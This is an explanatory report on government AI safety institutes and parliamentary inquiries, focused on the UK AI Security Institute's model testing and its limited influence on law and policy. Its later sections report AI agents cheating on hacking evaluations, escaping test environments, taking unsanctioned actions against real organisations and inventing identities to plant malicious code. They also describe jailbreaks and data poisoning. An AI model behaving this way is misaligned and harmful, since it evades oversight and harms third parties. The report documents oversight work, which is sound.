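# Government AI safety institutes, expert panels and parliamentary hearings since 2022: what they produced and how much they influenced policy

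## What these bodies are and how their influence can be judged

Since late 2022, governments and legislatures have taken advice on advanced artificial intelligence (AI) mainly from AI safety institutes, expert panels and parliamentary inquiries. The US company OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Within a year, the British and American governments had announced institutes to examine frontier models, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, count similar organisations in ten countries besides the United Kingdom. These bodies have published many test results, reports and recommendations. How far they changed what governments and companies did is harder to establish, because nearly all of them can only advise.

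### Three kinds of body

An AI safety institute is a technical body inside or close to government. Kore and Dhawan, in *The Global Landscape of AI Safety Institutes*, say its three objectives are to evaluate AI systems, research how to assess their risks, and pass information between governments, companies and academics. To evaluate a model, staff may run automated tests of its abilities, try to provoke harmful output (red-teaming), measure how much it helps a person with a dangerous task, or observe it working with some autonomy as an agent. Institutes particularly value pre-deployment testing, which takes place before release, while the developer can still change the model. Good results do not certify that a model is safe, and the UK institute does not declare any system safe.

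The institutes usually lack legal force. Companies give the UK institute access to models under voluntary agreements, with no legal duty to do so. Cavanaugh and Camilleri describe how fragile this arrangement can be: in September 2026 the White House asked the leading developers to withhold new models from the UK institute until US agencies had finished their own reviews, and 17 days passed before access resumed. The US institute is in a similar position. It is housed in NIST, the US standards agency, whose official page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists voluntary agreements, voluntary standards and unclassified evaluations among the institute's tasks, but no power to demand a model or make rules. The institute also had no basis in an act of Congress in June 2026, when a House of Representatives committee advanced a bill to provide one,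 according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

An expert panel is a group of specialists a government appoints to study a question and report on it. Some panels dissolve after one report and others are permanent. They rarely have laboratories or access to unreleased models, so they work from published research and testimony. The Harvard scholar Carol Weiss explained their appeal to politicians in *Evaluation for Decisions*, a 1987 address to American evaluators. She observed that commission members usually come from different parts of society, such as industry, labour and the universities, and settle their differences before they report, so policymakers can embrace the report without fear of major opposition. President Trump has commissioned a report on AI risks from one such panel, his Council of Advisors on Science and Technology.

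In a parliamentary inquiry, a committee of legislators takes written and oral evidence, often in public, and publishes recommendations. A British House of Commons committee can summon witnesses and documents, and the government by custom replies to its reports, but the committee cannot change the law. US congressional committees also draft and advance bills, though a bill still needs the approval of both chambers and normally the president's signature.

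The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), an inquiry report by eleven British MPs from three parties, identifies ten gaps in the British framework. These include the lack of any statute that gives public authorities access to models, requires developers to report incidents, or allows anyone to restrict or halt a deployment. The MPs note that the UK institute "is not a regulator". They write that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access before release, or action when the public and company assessments of a model's safety differ.

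The European Union's AI Office is the one clear exception to this pattern. The Centre for Future Generations' *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, a comparison from autumn 2024, found that only the AI Office had regulatory powers, because it also enforces the EU's AI Act. The think tank doubted that testing and enforcement belong in the same office, since companies may be warier of a tester that can also punish them.

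### The summits and the spread of institutes

International summits gave the institutes much of their early momentum. The United Kingdom held the first summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 and launched its institute that month, building on a taskforce from April of that year. The United States also announced its institute that November, and Japan followed in early 2024.

At the second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, governments agreed to form a network of institutes, and sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google, Samsung and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each company promised to publish a safety framework defining when a model's risks would become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below that point. The companies also agreed to consider the results of outside evaluations, including those by governments,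 as appropriate. None of this was legally binding. Participants in Seoul also agreed to develop shared thresholds for severe risk by the next summit. The Centre for Future Generations called this an open technical problem.

Kore and Dhawan record that by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, safety had shrunk to a side event, and that US Vice President JD Vance said the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". The British government renamed its institute the AI Security Institute the same month. The summit titles reflect some of this political shift. Britain had hosted an AI Safety Summit, France hosted an AI Action Summit, and India hosted the fourth summit, the AI Impact Summit, in February 2026. This shift matters for judging influence because an institute can lose its audience while the quality of its work stays the same.

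The institutes differ widely in origin and resources. The table relies mainly on the Centre for Future Generations' comparison, so it lists the hosts as of 2024. The dates for France and Singapore are when leaders were appointed.

| Institute | Starting date | Host | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | November 2023 (taskforce: April 2023) | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | £100 million initially; yearly funding at the 2024/25 level promised until 2030 |
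| United States | November 2023 (announcement) | National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) | $10 million a year |
| Japan | February 2024 | Information-technology Promotion Agency | Unclear |
| European Union (AI Office) | May 2024 | European Commission | €46.5 million for setting up |
| France (AI Evaluation Center) | July 2024 | Two national institutes, for computer science (Inria) and for metrology (LNE) | Unclear |
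| Singapore (Digital Trust Centre) | June 2022 | Info-communications Media and Development Authority | S$50 million for setting up |
| Canada | 2024 | Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada | C$50 million over five years |

These sums are hard to rank because some are one-off grants and others are annual budgets. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, put the American budget at about one-eighth of the British one, although most of the leading developers are based in the United States.

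### Why influence is hard to measure

Staff numbers, published tests and software tools are easy to count, but they measure activity rather than influence. A body has influence when someone decides differently because of its work, and much of the evidence for that is not public.

Confidentiality is one reason their influence is hard to judge. President Trump issued an order asking companies to share previews of powerful models with the government before release, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The White House completed the framework for this voluntary testing in August 2026 but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The US institute has also stopped releasing its research, and in August members of Congress began asking why, ABC News reported. The UK institute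 has a technical justification for withholding details of its methods, because developers could otherwise tune a model to pass its tests. Occasionally an institute's advice becomes public, as when the AI Security Institute's letter of 29 November 2026 to Prime Minister Andy Burnham appeared on the British government's website the next day. A published letter shows what the institute advised, but not whether the prime minister acted on it.

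A second difficulty is that policy has many causes. Newson, King and colleagues (2018), in *Looking both ways*, reviewed 144 studies of how health research affects policy and found two main approaches. Some researchers start from a piece of research and trace its effects forward. This keeps the research in focus but can lead them to credit it with changes that had other causes. Others start from a decision and trace its sources backward, which gives a more realistic picture of policymaking but often cannot isolate the influence of any single study. Both approaches lack a counterfactual, since no one can observe what Britain would have done without its AI institute. Effects can also take years to appear.

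Recent British events show why influence is hard to attribute. AI agents broke out of test environments and accessed government systems shortly before the MPs and the institute addressed the government in November 2026, and the MPs cite these incidents. If ministers legislated in 2027, the committee, the institute and the incidents would all be plausible causes, and they would not be independent of one another.

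Governments choose their advisers, so a minister who already favours light regulation can appoint experts who agree, and their report will match the eventual policy without having caused it. Agreement between advice and policy is therefore weak evidence of influence. The evidence is stronger when the panel included people with opposing interests, or when the government followed advice it had not wanted.

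### Three ways of using advice

Research on how governments use evidence distinguishes instrumental, conceptual and symbolic use, terms that can also describe these cases. *Accelerating the conceptual use of behavioral health research in juvenile court decision-making*, a public health study protocol, traces the typology to Weiss and credits later scholars, notably Pelz, with expanding it.

- Instrumental use means that advice directly changes a particular decision. Example: a company postpones a release because an institute's testers found a flaw.
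- Conceptual use means that advice changes how decision-makers understand a problem, without settling any one decision. Example: after reading a panel's report, ministers begin to treat AI as a matter of national security.
- Symbolic use means that officials cite a body or its work to justify a decision they have already taken, or to show that they are doing something. Example: a government that has ruled out legislation points to its institute as proof that the risks are under control.

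The example of symbolic use resembles a criticism reported by Kore and Dhawan, that governments may use institutes to delay or replace stricter regulation. Defenders see the institutes as the technical groundwork that good regulation needs. Symbolic use is not always improper, however. The systematic review *Research evidence use in local government-led public health interventions* reports the view of Weiss and colleagues that it can serve a purpose as long as nobody distorts or omits findings.

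Weiss expected instrumental use to be uncommon. AcaWiki's *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization*, a summary of her 1979 paper, lists the conditions for a commissioned study to settle a decision. The decision must be well defined, there must be people with the authority to make it, and the outcome must depend at least partly on information. The findings must be clear, arrive in time and not run against strong political interests. Weiss called this an "extraordinary concatenation of circumstances". Studies that had a direct effect usually concerned narrow, low-level decisions. By the same logic, an AI institute is more likely to get a developer to fix a specific weakness than to persuade a cabinet to regulate the industry.

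Weiss's alternative was "enlightenment", in which ideas from research gradually become part of what people commonly assume. In her account, officials turn to research mostly to gain a general understanding of a problem. Conaway, an education policy specialist writing about Weiss's work, thinks this conceptual use is probably far more common than instrumental use, which is plausible. But supporters of an advisory body that has changed no decisions can still say that it changed how people think, and this claim is difficult to refute. It is credible only where there is some evidence, such as a new term in official documents or ministers' attention to a risk they had previously ignored. Weiss also warned that enlightenment can spread wrong generalisations as easily as sound ones.

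The categories also overlap in practice. In the 1987 address, Weiss said that evaluation findings can warn of a problem, guide a reform, recast an issue or help mobilise support. A single test report on an AI model could do all four for different readers.

### Four questions, and an invented case

Newson and colleagues suggest that the best approach may be to combine forward and backward tracing. Four questions do this for an advisory body on AI:

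1. What did the body produce?
2. Who received it?
3. Which decision changed?
4. What else could explain the change?

The same questions apply to advice that a government rejected. No decision changed in that case, so the aim is to find out what outweighed the advice.

In the invented country of Norland, the AI safety institute tests an unreleased model in March and finds that it can guide a beginner through an attack on a waterworks' control system. The developer releases the model three weeks late. In June the interior minister thanks the institute in a speech and announces that AI companies will have to report serious incidents within 72 hours.

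The institute produced a confidential twelve-page report and a one-page public summary that left out the waterworks. The full report went to the developer and the interior minister, while members of parliament saw only the summary. The release date and the reporting rule may both have changed, and they should be judged separately because each change has different alternative explanations.

The evidence suggests that the institute's tests caused the delay, which would be an instrumental use of its work on a narrow question. The developer's own safety notes describe a new filter against the same requests that the testers had used, and the company had no other known reason to wait.

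The institute probably influenced the deadline in the reporting rule, but not the decision to introduce the rule. The governing party had promised such a rule in its manifesto a year earlier, the ministry's first draft dates from January, two months before the test, and in April hackers shut down a waterworks in a neighbouring country. The minister's thanks therefore look largely symbolic, except on the deadline. The January draft gave companies 30 days to report, and the final text gives them 72 hours, the limit that the institute had recommended in its confidential report. An outside observer who had not seen the January draft would have known only about the test in March, the rule in June and the minister's thanks, and might well have credited the institute with the whole rule.

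## The UK AI Security Institute: its testing and its effect on AI companies

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a good place to look for real cases like the invented one in Norland. It had tested more than 30 frontier models by the end of 2025, and its leaders say that developers have fixed flaws the testers found. Companies are free to ignore AISI, so any change they make because of its findings is a sign of influence.

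### From taskforce to security institute

The institute grew out of the Foundation Model Taskforce, which Rishi Sunak's government announced in April 2023 and soon renamed the Frontier AI Taskforce. A foundation model is a large model that developers can adapt to many purposes. The technology investor Ian Hogarth joined as the taskforce's chair in June 2023. In AISI's *Fourth progress report* (2024), he recalled that the science department had a single AI researcher when he joined. By May 2024 the team had more than 30 technical researchers.

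The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute in November 2023. The institute's founding paper, the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), defined its mission as minimising "surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. Early tests would cover abilities that could help criminals or attackers, effects on society, the strength of a model's safeguards, and abilities that could lead to people losing control of AI systems. The institute would not give models a pass or fail, and it would not be responsible for decisions to release them. Ministers hoped its findings would provide early warning and help companies and governments make better decisions.

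By mid-2026 AISI reported funding of £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff and priority access to over £1.5 billion worth of public computing power. Many of the staff came from the companies whose models they test. Jade Leung, the chief technology officer, had led the governance team at OpenAI. Geoffrey Irving, the chief scientist, and Chris Summerfield, the research director, had between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Such staff know how developers build and defend their models, but testers with close ties to the industry may find it harder to be blunt with companies.

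The institute's leadership changed during 2026. Adam Beaumont, formerly chief AI officer of the intelligence agency GCHQ, had been running it as interim director. By November its directors were Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, who signed its letter to the prime minister that month. Leung, who had also been the prime minister's adviser on AI, gave up both full-time posts at the end of September and became the institute's vice-chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). By November the institute's government page listed it under the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister, instead of the science department.

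The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced the change of name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. According to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* (2025), the institute gained a criminal misuse team, which would work with the Home Office on problems such as AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. It also gained closer links with the defence ministry's laboratory and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). It would no longer work on bias or freedom of speech.

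In *AI Security Institute*, a written statement to Parliament, Kyle (2025) said the new name better reflected priorities the team had always had. That was only partly true, because ministers had planned in the founding paper to test for biased outputs and effects on democracy. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies the social effects of data and AI, was disappointed. Its associate director, Michael Birtwhistle, said the government appeared to be turning from safety towards national security, UKAuthority reported.

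The research changed less than the new name suggests. AISI's list of publications includes studies from after February 2025 on how chatbots persuade people, whether they misinform voters, and whether AI systems could copy themselves without permission. Kyle also mentioned in his statement that danger might come from the models themselves, not only from people misusing them.

### How a test before release works

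Under a voluntary agreement, a developer gives the institute an unreleased version of a model to test. The testers often want some of its protections removed. Companies usually surround a model with classifiers, which are filters that detect and block dangerous requests. According to the institute's *Incident Report* (2026), it can switch these off because it is a trusted partner. Testers can then find out what the model could do for someone who had found a way round the filters, as well as what an ordinary user could obtain with them on.

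Companies sometimes have little time to act on the institute's findings before launch. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the institute ran its hardest hacking test on a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November 2026. OpenAI launched the model about a week later. A company can repair a filter in that time, but it could hardly retrain a large model.

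The testers next measure what the model can do. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which the institute released in December 2025, describes several kinds of task:

- Question sets test knowledge. The biology and chemistry sets each contain more than 280 open-ended questions, on which people with doctorates or similar experience scored 38% and 48%.
- Capture-the-flag tasks are hacking puzzles in which the model must exploit a weakness to find a hidden piece of data.
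- Long-form tasks require a complete piece of work, such as instructions for a laboratory experiment. A grading model marks the instructions out of ten, and a mark below five means that an essential part is missing. Staff checked some of the instructions in a real laboratory.
- Cyber ranges are simulated computer networks that a model has to break into over many steps, working as an agent.
- Uplift studies compare people who have the model's help with people who have only the internet.

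The institute usually repeats each task ten times because a model can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. Testers can also raise a model's score by giving it better supporting software or a larger computing budget, so a low score may reflect a weak test. The institute acknowledges that it may generally underestimate what models can do.

A separate team attacks the safeguards by looking for jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to answer requests it should refuse. The team records how much expert work each one takes. The most serious are universal jailbreaks, which work for many different harmful requests. The institute has also developed an automated method of finding them.

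The testers then report to the developer, which decides whether to fix a flaw, limit access to the model, delay the release or go ahead. The founding paper expressed hope that companies would act on risks governments identified, but it did not require them to. If the developer fixes a flaw, testers can repeat the earlier attacks to check that the fix works.

The institute withholds details of its most dangerous test tasks from the public, and in its Trends Report it combined results from many models instead of comparing developers. It has since published cyber results for named models, but sometimes only after their release. It published its findings on GPT-6.2 Astra on 1 December, about two weeks after the launch, too late for anyone outside government and the company to use them to argue for a delay.

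### What the tests found up to 2025

The institute's first published results came from a baseline exercise in April 2024. Its staff tested language models already on the market, so they needed no special access. The tests covered hacking, chemistry and biology, autonomous action, and safeguards. In some subjects the models supplied knowledge that people could use for good or harm, but they struggled in others. The clearest finding was that even basic jailbreaks got past the safeguards.

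That spring the institute also released its testing software, Inspect, free to the public. Researchers can use it to set a model a series of tasks, give it tools, hold multi-turn conversations with it and have another model grade the answers. The institute added dozens of ready-made tests in November 2024. Shared software makes it easier for companies and governments to run the same tests and compare results. Beaumont (2025), in *Our 2025 year in review*, wrote that governments, companies and academics around the world used the institute's tools. This suggests the institute has had some influence on how developers measure risk, though a company can use the software and still ignore a bad result.

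The British and American institutes agreed in April 2024 to test models jointly. They published two joint evaluations that year, one of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 19 November and one of OpenAI's o1 on 18 December. Both institutes had tested the models before deployment.

The Trends Report combined two years of results. In late 2023 the best models completed fewer than 5% of the software tasks that would take a person at least an hour, and by mid-2025 they completed more than 40%. On hacking tasks suited to someone with less than a year's experience, the success rate rose from just over 10% in early 2024 to 50%. The institute estimated that the length of the hacking tasks models could finish alone was doubling about every eight months. In simplified tests of whether a model could copy itself to other computers, the success rate rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025,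 though staff had seen no model try this spontaneously.

One of the uplift studies is especially useful because it had a comparison group. People without scientific training tried to write instructions for recovering a virus in the laboratory. Those who could use frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible plan compared with those who had only the internet, although writing a feasible plan is easier than carrying it out. The confidence interval ran from 2.8 to 7.9, so the models clearly helped, but it is uncertain how much.

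### From Claude Mythos to GPT-6.2 Astra

In 2026 the institute's hacking tests became its most prominent work. Its simulated networks included The Last Ones, a small and weakly defended company network, and Cooling Tower, an industrial control system. In April Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 2 of 10, according to the technology site gentic.news. That difference is too small to rank the two models. A newer version of Mythos Preview then solved both networks, according to the news report *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*.

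The earlier networks contained a weak path planted for models to find. The next one, Zero Energy, had no planted path and followed many of the recommended practices for defending a company. The institute spent five months building it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the NCSC reviewed the design. Both of OpenAI's newest models solved it the first time the institute tried them.

| Model | Simulated network | Successful runs |
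|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 2 of 10, later 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 completed |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

GPT-6.2 Astra needed a median of 15.4 hours and $168 of computing per success, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which the institute had not seen in its earlier simulations. De Zoete wrote that the team had expected the test to last much longer. A test that every new model passes can still be used to compare their speed and cost, but not to find the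 limits of their abilities.

The test conditions favoured the attacker. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), AISI stresses that it had disabled the models' cyber safeguards, so the results do not show what a customer could do with the public versions. Nobody defended the network during the test, and a set-up error gave the models more initial access than the designers intended. Even so, the change since April was large, because the models had found their own way into a network that professionals had tried to secure.

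Two other findings from 2026 make such scores harder to interpret. In July the institute reported that models had cheated in all its evaluations of hacking ability, so a success does not always mean that a model solved the problem as intended. The institute also found that giving AI agents larger computing budgets changed both their measured ability and the apparent speed of progress.

The institute's tests caused a serious incident in July 2026. In 10 of 122 runs of a hacking exercise, AI agents with open internet access took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them. One agent invented identities to try to get malicious code into a public software project. Staff stopped the runs within about an hour of being alerted, found no resulting harm and published an account. They then began to restrict internet access, introduce live monitoring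 and arrange an outside review.

The incident also shaped the institute's later research. In September its staff reported that GPT-6 Astra attempted similar attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. The simulations measured how models tend to behave, while most of the hacking tests measure only their capabilities.

### The promise of access

Before the Bletchley summit, Sunak announced that leading companies had pledged to give the taskforce "priority access" to their systems. At the summit, eleven countries and companies including Meta, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to collaborate on safety evaluations. Neither the pledge nor the agreement specified which models the testers would see, how early, or with which protections removed, so a company could offer very little access and still claim to have kept its word.

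Press reports in 2024 said that companies had not given the promised access. Hogarth gave a more favourable account that May, describing "real engagement from the leading companies" on testing before release. He said the institute had already tested one frontier model before its deployment, as the chancellor had announced in the Budget, but he did not name the model or its developer. Both accounts can be true. Testing had started, but half a year after Bletchley the institute had publicly disclosed only one such test.

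Access improved after that. Besides the two joint tests of late 2024, the institute examined a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025 and GPT-6.2 Astra in 2026. It also signed a research agreement with Google DeepMind and began working with Microsoft. But the models it has publicly named as tested before release come mainly from Anthropic and OpenAI, and their cooperation is little evidence of whether Meta or the Chinese developers would cooperate too. If a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works, anyone can test the model without permission, but only after its release.

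Cooperation is probably worthwhile for companies because they receive free tests from specialists who can draw on secret government knowledge about weapons and cyberattacks. This incentive did not prevent the 17-day interruption that followed the White House's request in September 2026. British MPs have discussed a statutory right of access, which would protect the institute if a company changed its mind but might not settle a conflict with Washington over models built in the United States.

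### What companies changed

The institute's best claim to have changed companies' behaviour is its work on safeguards. Beaumont wrote that its work with OpenAI and Anthropic on biological misuse had exposed dozens of vulnerabilities, including new universal jailbreaks, and that its collaboration with developers had led to concrete fixes. If so, the companies made instrumental use of its findings, on the kind of narrow problem where Weiss thought such use most likely. Developers would want to fix a reported jailbreak before criminals discovered it.

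However, the claim comes from the institute's own director, in a list of the year's achievements. Beaumont did not say how many of the vulnerabilities the companies repaired or how long the repairs took. Evidence from the companies would be stronger. OpenAI describes "rigorous internal and external jailbreak testing and remediation" for GPT-6 Astra, followed by tests to check that the old attacks no longer worked. This confirms that outside testing leads to repairs, but it does not show which repairs resulted from the British team's findings or which flaws OpenAI's own staff would have found anyway.

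System cards, the safety documents that developers publish with new models, are limited as evidence in the same way. A card that names the institute among a model's testers shows that the company gave it access and wanted readers to know. The card shows influence only if it also describes a flaw the institute found and what the company did about it. A mention alone may be symbolic use, in which the name of a government body reassures customers.

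Some safeguards improved while the institute was testing them. For some kinds of malicious request, its experts needed 40 times as much effort to jailbreak one model as another released six months earlier. The institute's reports may have contributed to this, but the companies also had their own security teams, customers to reassure and published safety commitments to keep. The strength of safeguards varied between models, and by the end of 2025 the institute had found weaknesses in every system it had tested.

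Some of the institute's work also concerns how companies train and supervise their models. Working with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, it found that planting hidden behaviour in a model by corrupting a small amount of its training data may be easier than researchers had believed. In 2026 it tested the systems developers use to monitor AI agents inside their own companies. This work could change developers' practices, but the effects would be gradual and hard to trace, like those Weiss called "enlightenment".

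A delayed release would be more visible evidence of the institute's influence. In two cases in 2026, a company held back a model because of its hacking abilities. The first was Mythos Preview. Anthropic restricted its availability, according to Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* (2026). The UK institute's tests confirmed that the model was unusually capable, but this does not show that the tests caused the restriction, since Anthropic could observe the same abilities itself.

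The second was OpenAI's Astra, whose release the company postponed in August after safety testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). OpenAI based its caution on preliminary results from its own evaluations, which were strong enough that it could not rule out a "Critical" level of hacking ability. Under the company's safety framework, a model reaches that level if it can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. The public explanation for the delay is therefore based on the company's own tests and rules. Neither case is good evidence that a finding by the UK institute has delayed or prevented a release.

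GPT-6.2 Astra went on sale even though it had broken into the institute's hardest network in every run. The testers had switched off safeguards that OpenAI kept on in the public version. OpenAI rated the model "Critical" at launch. The institute's tests ended before then, so they may have informed the rating, but OpenAI had already been unable to rule out a "Critical" rating for Astra in August, three months before the launch.

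## The UK institute and Parliament: the effect on British law and policy

Ministers expected the institute to inform legislation, though it was not responsible for making it. In the institute's 2023 founding paper, the UK government argued that governments could regulate AI effectively only once they understood it better, and that the institute would build up the evidence. Three years later, Britain still had no law on frontier models. Committees in both Houses of Parliament had asked for binding rules of some kind, the Labour Party had promised them, and the institute had warned the prime minister that AI might soon outpace anyone's ability to control it.

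### The inquiries of 2023 and 2024

Rishi Sunak's government set out its approach to regulating AI in a March 2023 white paper. Existing regulators would apply five principles to AI in their own fields: safety, transparency, fairness, accountability and a means of redress. Ministers planned no new regulator and, for the time being, no new law.

The Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee opened an inquiry into AI in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT appeared. In an interim report in August 2023, the committee listed twelve challenges for ministers and urged them to include a short AI bill in the next King's Speech, which sets out the laws the government plans for the coming session. The speech that November contained no such bill.

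In their final report, in May 2024, the MPs asked for less than they had before. They wanted the next government to be ready to legislate if it found gaps in regulators' powers, according to Computer Weekly's *Next UK government must be prepared to legislate on AI, say MPs*. Tech Monitor reported that they also wanted quarterly reviews of the strategy and more thought about what would trigger a decision to legislate, such as a model's performance or the computing power used to train it. A trigger published in 2024 would have been useful later, because the government would have had to explain in 2026 whether the newest models had passed it. The MPs praised how quickly the institute had started work, but they had also heard that some developers were refusing it access, and they asked the government to name any that did.

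The Lords Communications and Digital Committee had reported in February 2024 and was much more critical of the government's focus on catastrophic risk. In *Large language models and generative AI* (2024), its members described themselves as optimistic about the technology but thought some of the risks to public safety were credible. According to SCL, a British society for technology lawyers, they found that the government had taken too narrow a view of AI safety and risked making the country dependent on foreign technology firms. They also warned of regulatory capture, in which officials come to serve the companies they are supposed to oversee. Tech Monitor reported their complaint that ministers had spent too much time on existential risk and too little on cyberattacks and disinformation. They opposed a broad AI law but wanted compulsory safety tests for the riskiest models.

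Neither committee got the binding rules it wanted. Sunak's ministers conceded in February 2024 that every country would eventually need AI legislation, but only once the risks were better understood. The July 2024 general election then left Labour to answer the MPs' final report. The institute later turned towards hacking and criminal misuse, much as the peers had wanted. This is weak evidence of their influence, because a different government made the change a year after their report, for reasons of national security.

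### The bill that never came

Labour won the election with a manifesto that promised binding regulation for the few companies developing the most powerful models. The King's Speech of July 2024 repeated the intention in vaguer terms but did not include a bill. Ministers then repeatedly postponed the legislation, at one stage in favour of a broader bill that would also have covered copyright. The King's Speech of May 2026 did not include an AI bill either.

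Backbenchers kept asking for stronger AI regulation. In a Commons debate on 10 December 2025, the independent MP Iqbal Mohamed argued that inspectors can audit a regulated service when people provide it, but have no equivalent way to enforce the rules when an AI tool does (Hansard, 2025). He wanted Parliament to widen both the scope of regulation and the means of enforcing it.

In 2024 the government's reason for not legislating was that nobody understood the risks well enough, a problem an institute could help to solve. By late 2026 ministers were arguing that Britain might lose access to the models if it passed a law. Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, told BBC television on 6 December that a legal duty to have models independently tested before release would be counter-productive, and that no country could pass such a law on its own (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is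 ‘not something any one country could pass’*). He said the race was largely between the United States and China, and that having rules with nobody to regulate was as bad as having all the players and no rules. He added that it was "not as easy" as passing a law and watching the risks disappear (Corbett, 2026, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*). The institute cannot answer the objection about losing access with more test results, because it is about bargaining power.

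In September the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute. When the Liberal Democrat leader, Ed Davey, asked about this in the Commons, the prime minister, Andy Burnham, agreed that AI posed risks to national security and said it could also be a source of solutions, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. The Cabinet Office replied that the institute was still working with Anthropic and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release the week before. The same month, the White House asked developers to keep new models from the institute. It had dropped the request by 11 October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Times Higher Education's *UK scientists at risk of losing AI access ‘at a whim’* reported that MPs had separately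 pointed to American restrictions on some AI models as a sign of how exposed British research was.

### September and October 2026

On 4 September Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to the new minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan. In July several of OpenAI's agents had escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In her letter, the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), Onwurah asked whether the companies' voluntary commitments were still sufficient or whether ministers were considering statutory requirements. She also objected to Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, taking a global lobbying job with Anthropic while planning to remain chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds research, much of it on AI. Such ties between companies and public bodies make regulatory capture more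 likely.

Three days later *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026), a written statement to Parliament, gave the government's account of the summer's incidents. AI agents run by OpenAI, Anthropic and the institute had done things their operators did not intend. One had used a previously unknown flaw to break out of an isolated test environment. In another case hundreds of agents had coordinated for several days. Narayan stressed that all this had happened during testing or development, sometimes with safeguards deliberately lowered, and that standard security measures and thorough monitoring would almost certainly have prevented it.

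Narayan announced no duty on developers and did not say whether voluntary commitments were enough. His statement listed funding, including £115 million for a biosecurity programme and a team to respond to incidents involving AI agents. He also promised to consider whether official cyber security guidance and a planned code of practice should say more about autonomous systems. The institute would supply evidence for that work. The institute's influence is visible in how he described the problem, since he began with its finding that the length of hacking tasks models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024. This is conceptual use in the typology of the opening section.

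Also on 7 September, Liam Byrne, a Labour MP, wrote to the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, to complain about a delay in arranging a meeting (Byrne, 2026, *Business and Trade Committee meeting*). Byrne chairs the committee that became the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee. The committee had asked for the meeting in July and waited almost two months for a reply, and the date offered fell in a parliamentary recess. Byrne told de Zoete that this was not how Parliament expected public institutions to behave.

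Byrne also asked the minister about regulation. Narayan (2026) answered on 23 September that he was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". He denied writing to cabinet colleagues about AI regulation the week before, and enclosed a newspaper article he had written instead. In early October, Breese (2026) described the government in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* as unable to agree on how far the rules should go or which risks they should address.

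The next announcement came on 12 October, the day before Byrne's committee was due to question officials. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) contains these measures:

- Government departments would make more use of frontier AI for their own defence, after two pilots had helped to find and fix over a thousand potential weaknesses.
- Ministers would explore strengthening the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was already before Parliament, to cover new AI risks. One was loss of control, where an autonomous system evades human oversight.
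- They would look at how organisations could identify and report near misses as well as serious incidents.
- The institute and the NCSC would work out how to respond to an emergency caused by AI agents, which might spread faster than those the state is used to.
- Britain would support the new field of AI verification, which checks companies' claims about how they built and tested their systems. Details would follow.

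Narayan promised to legislate "wherever necessary". He urged companies not to release a system if they could not adequately control its risks, but he had no power to stop them.

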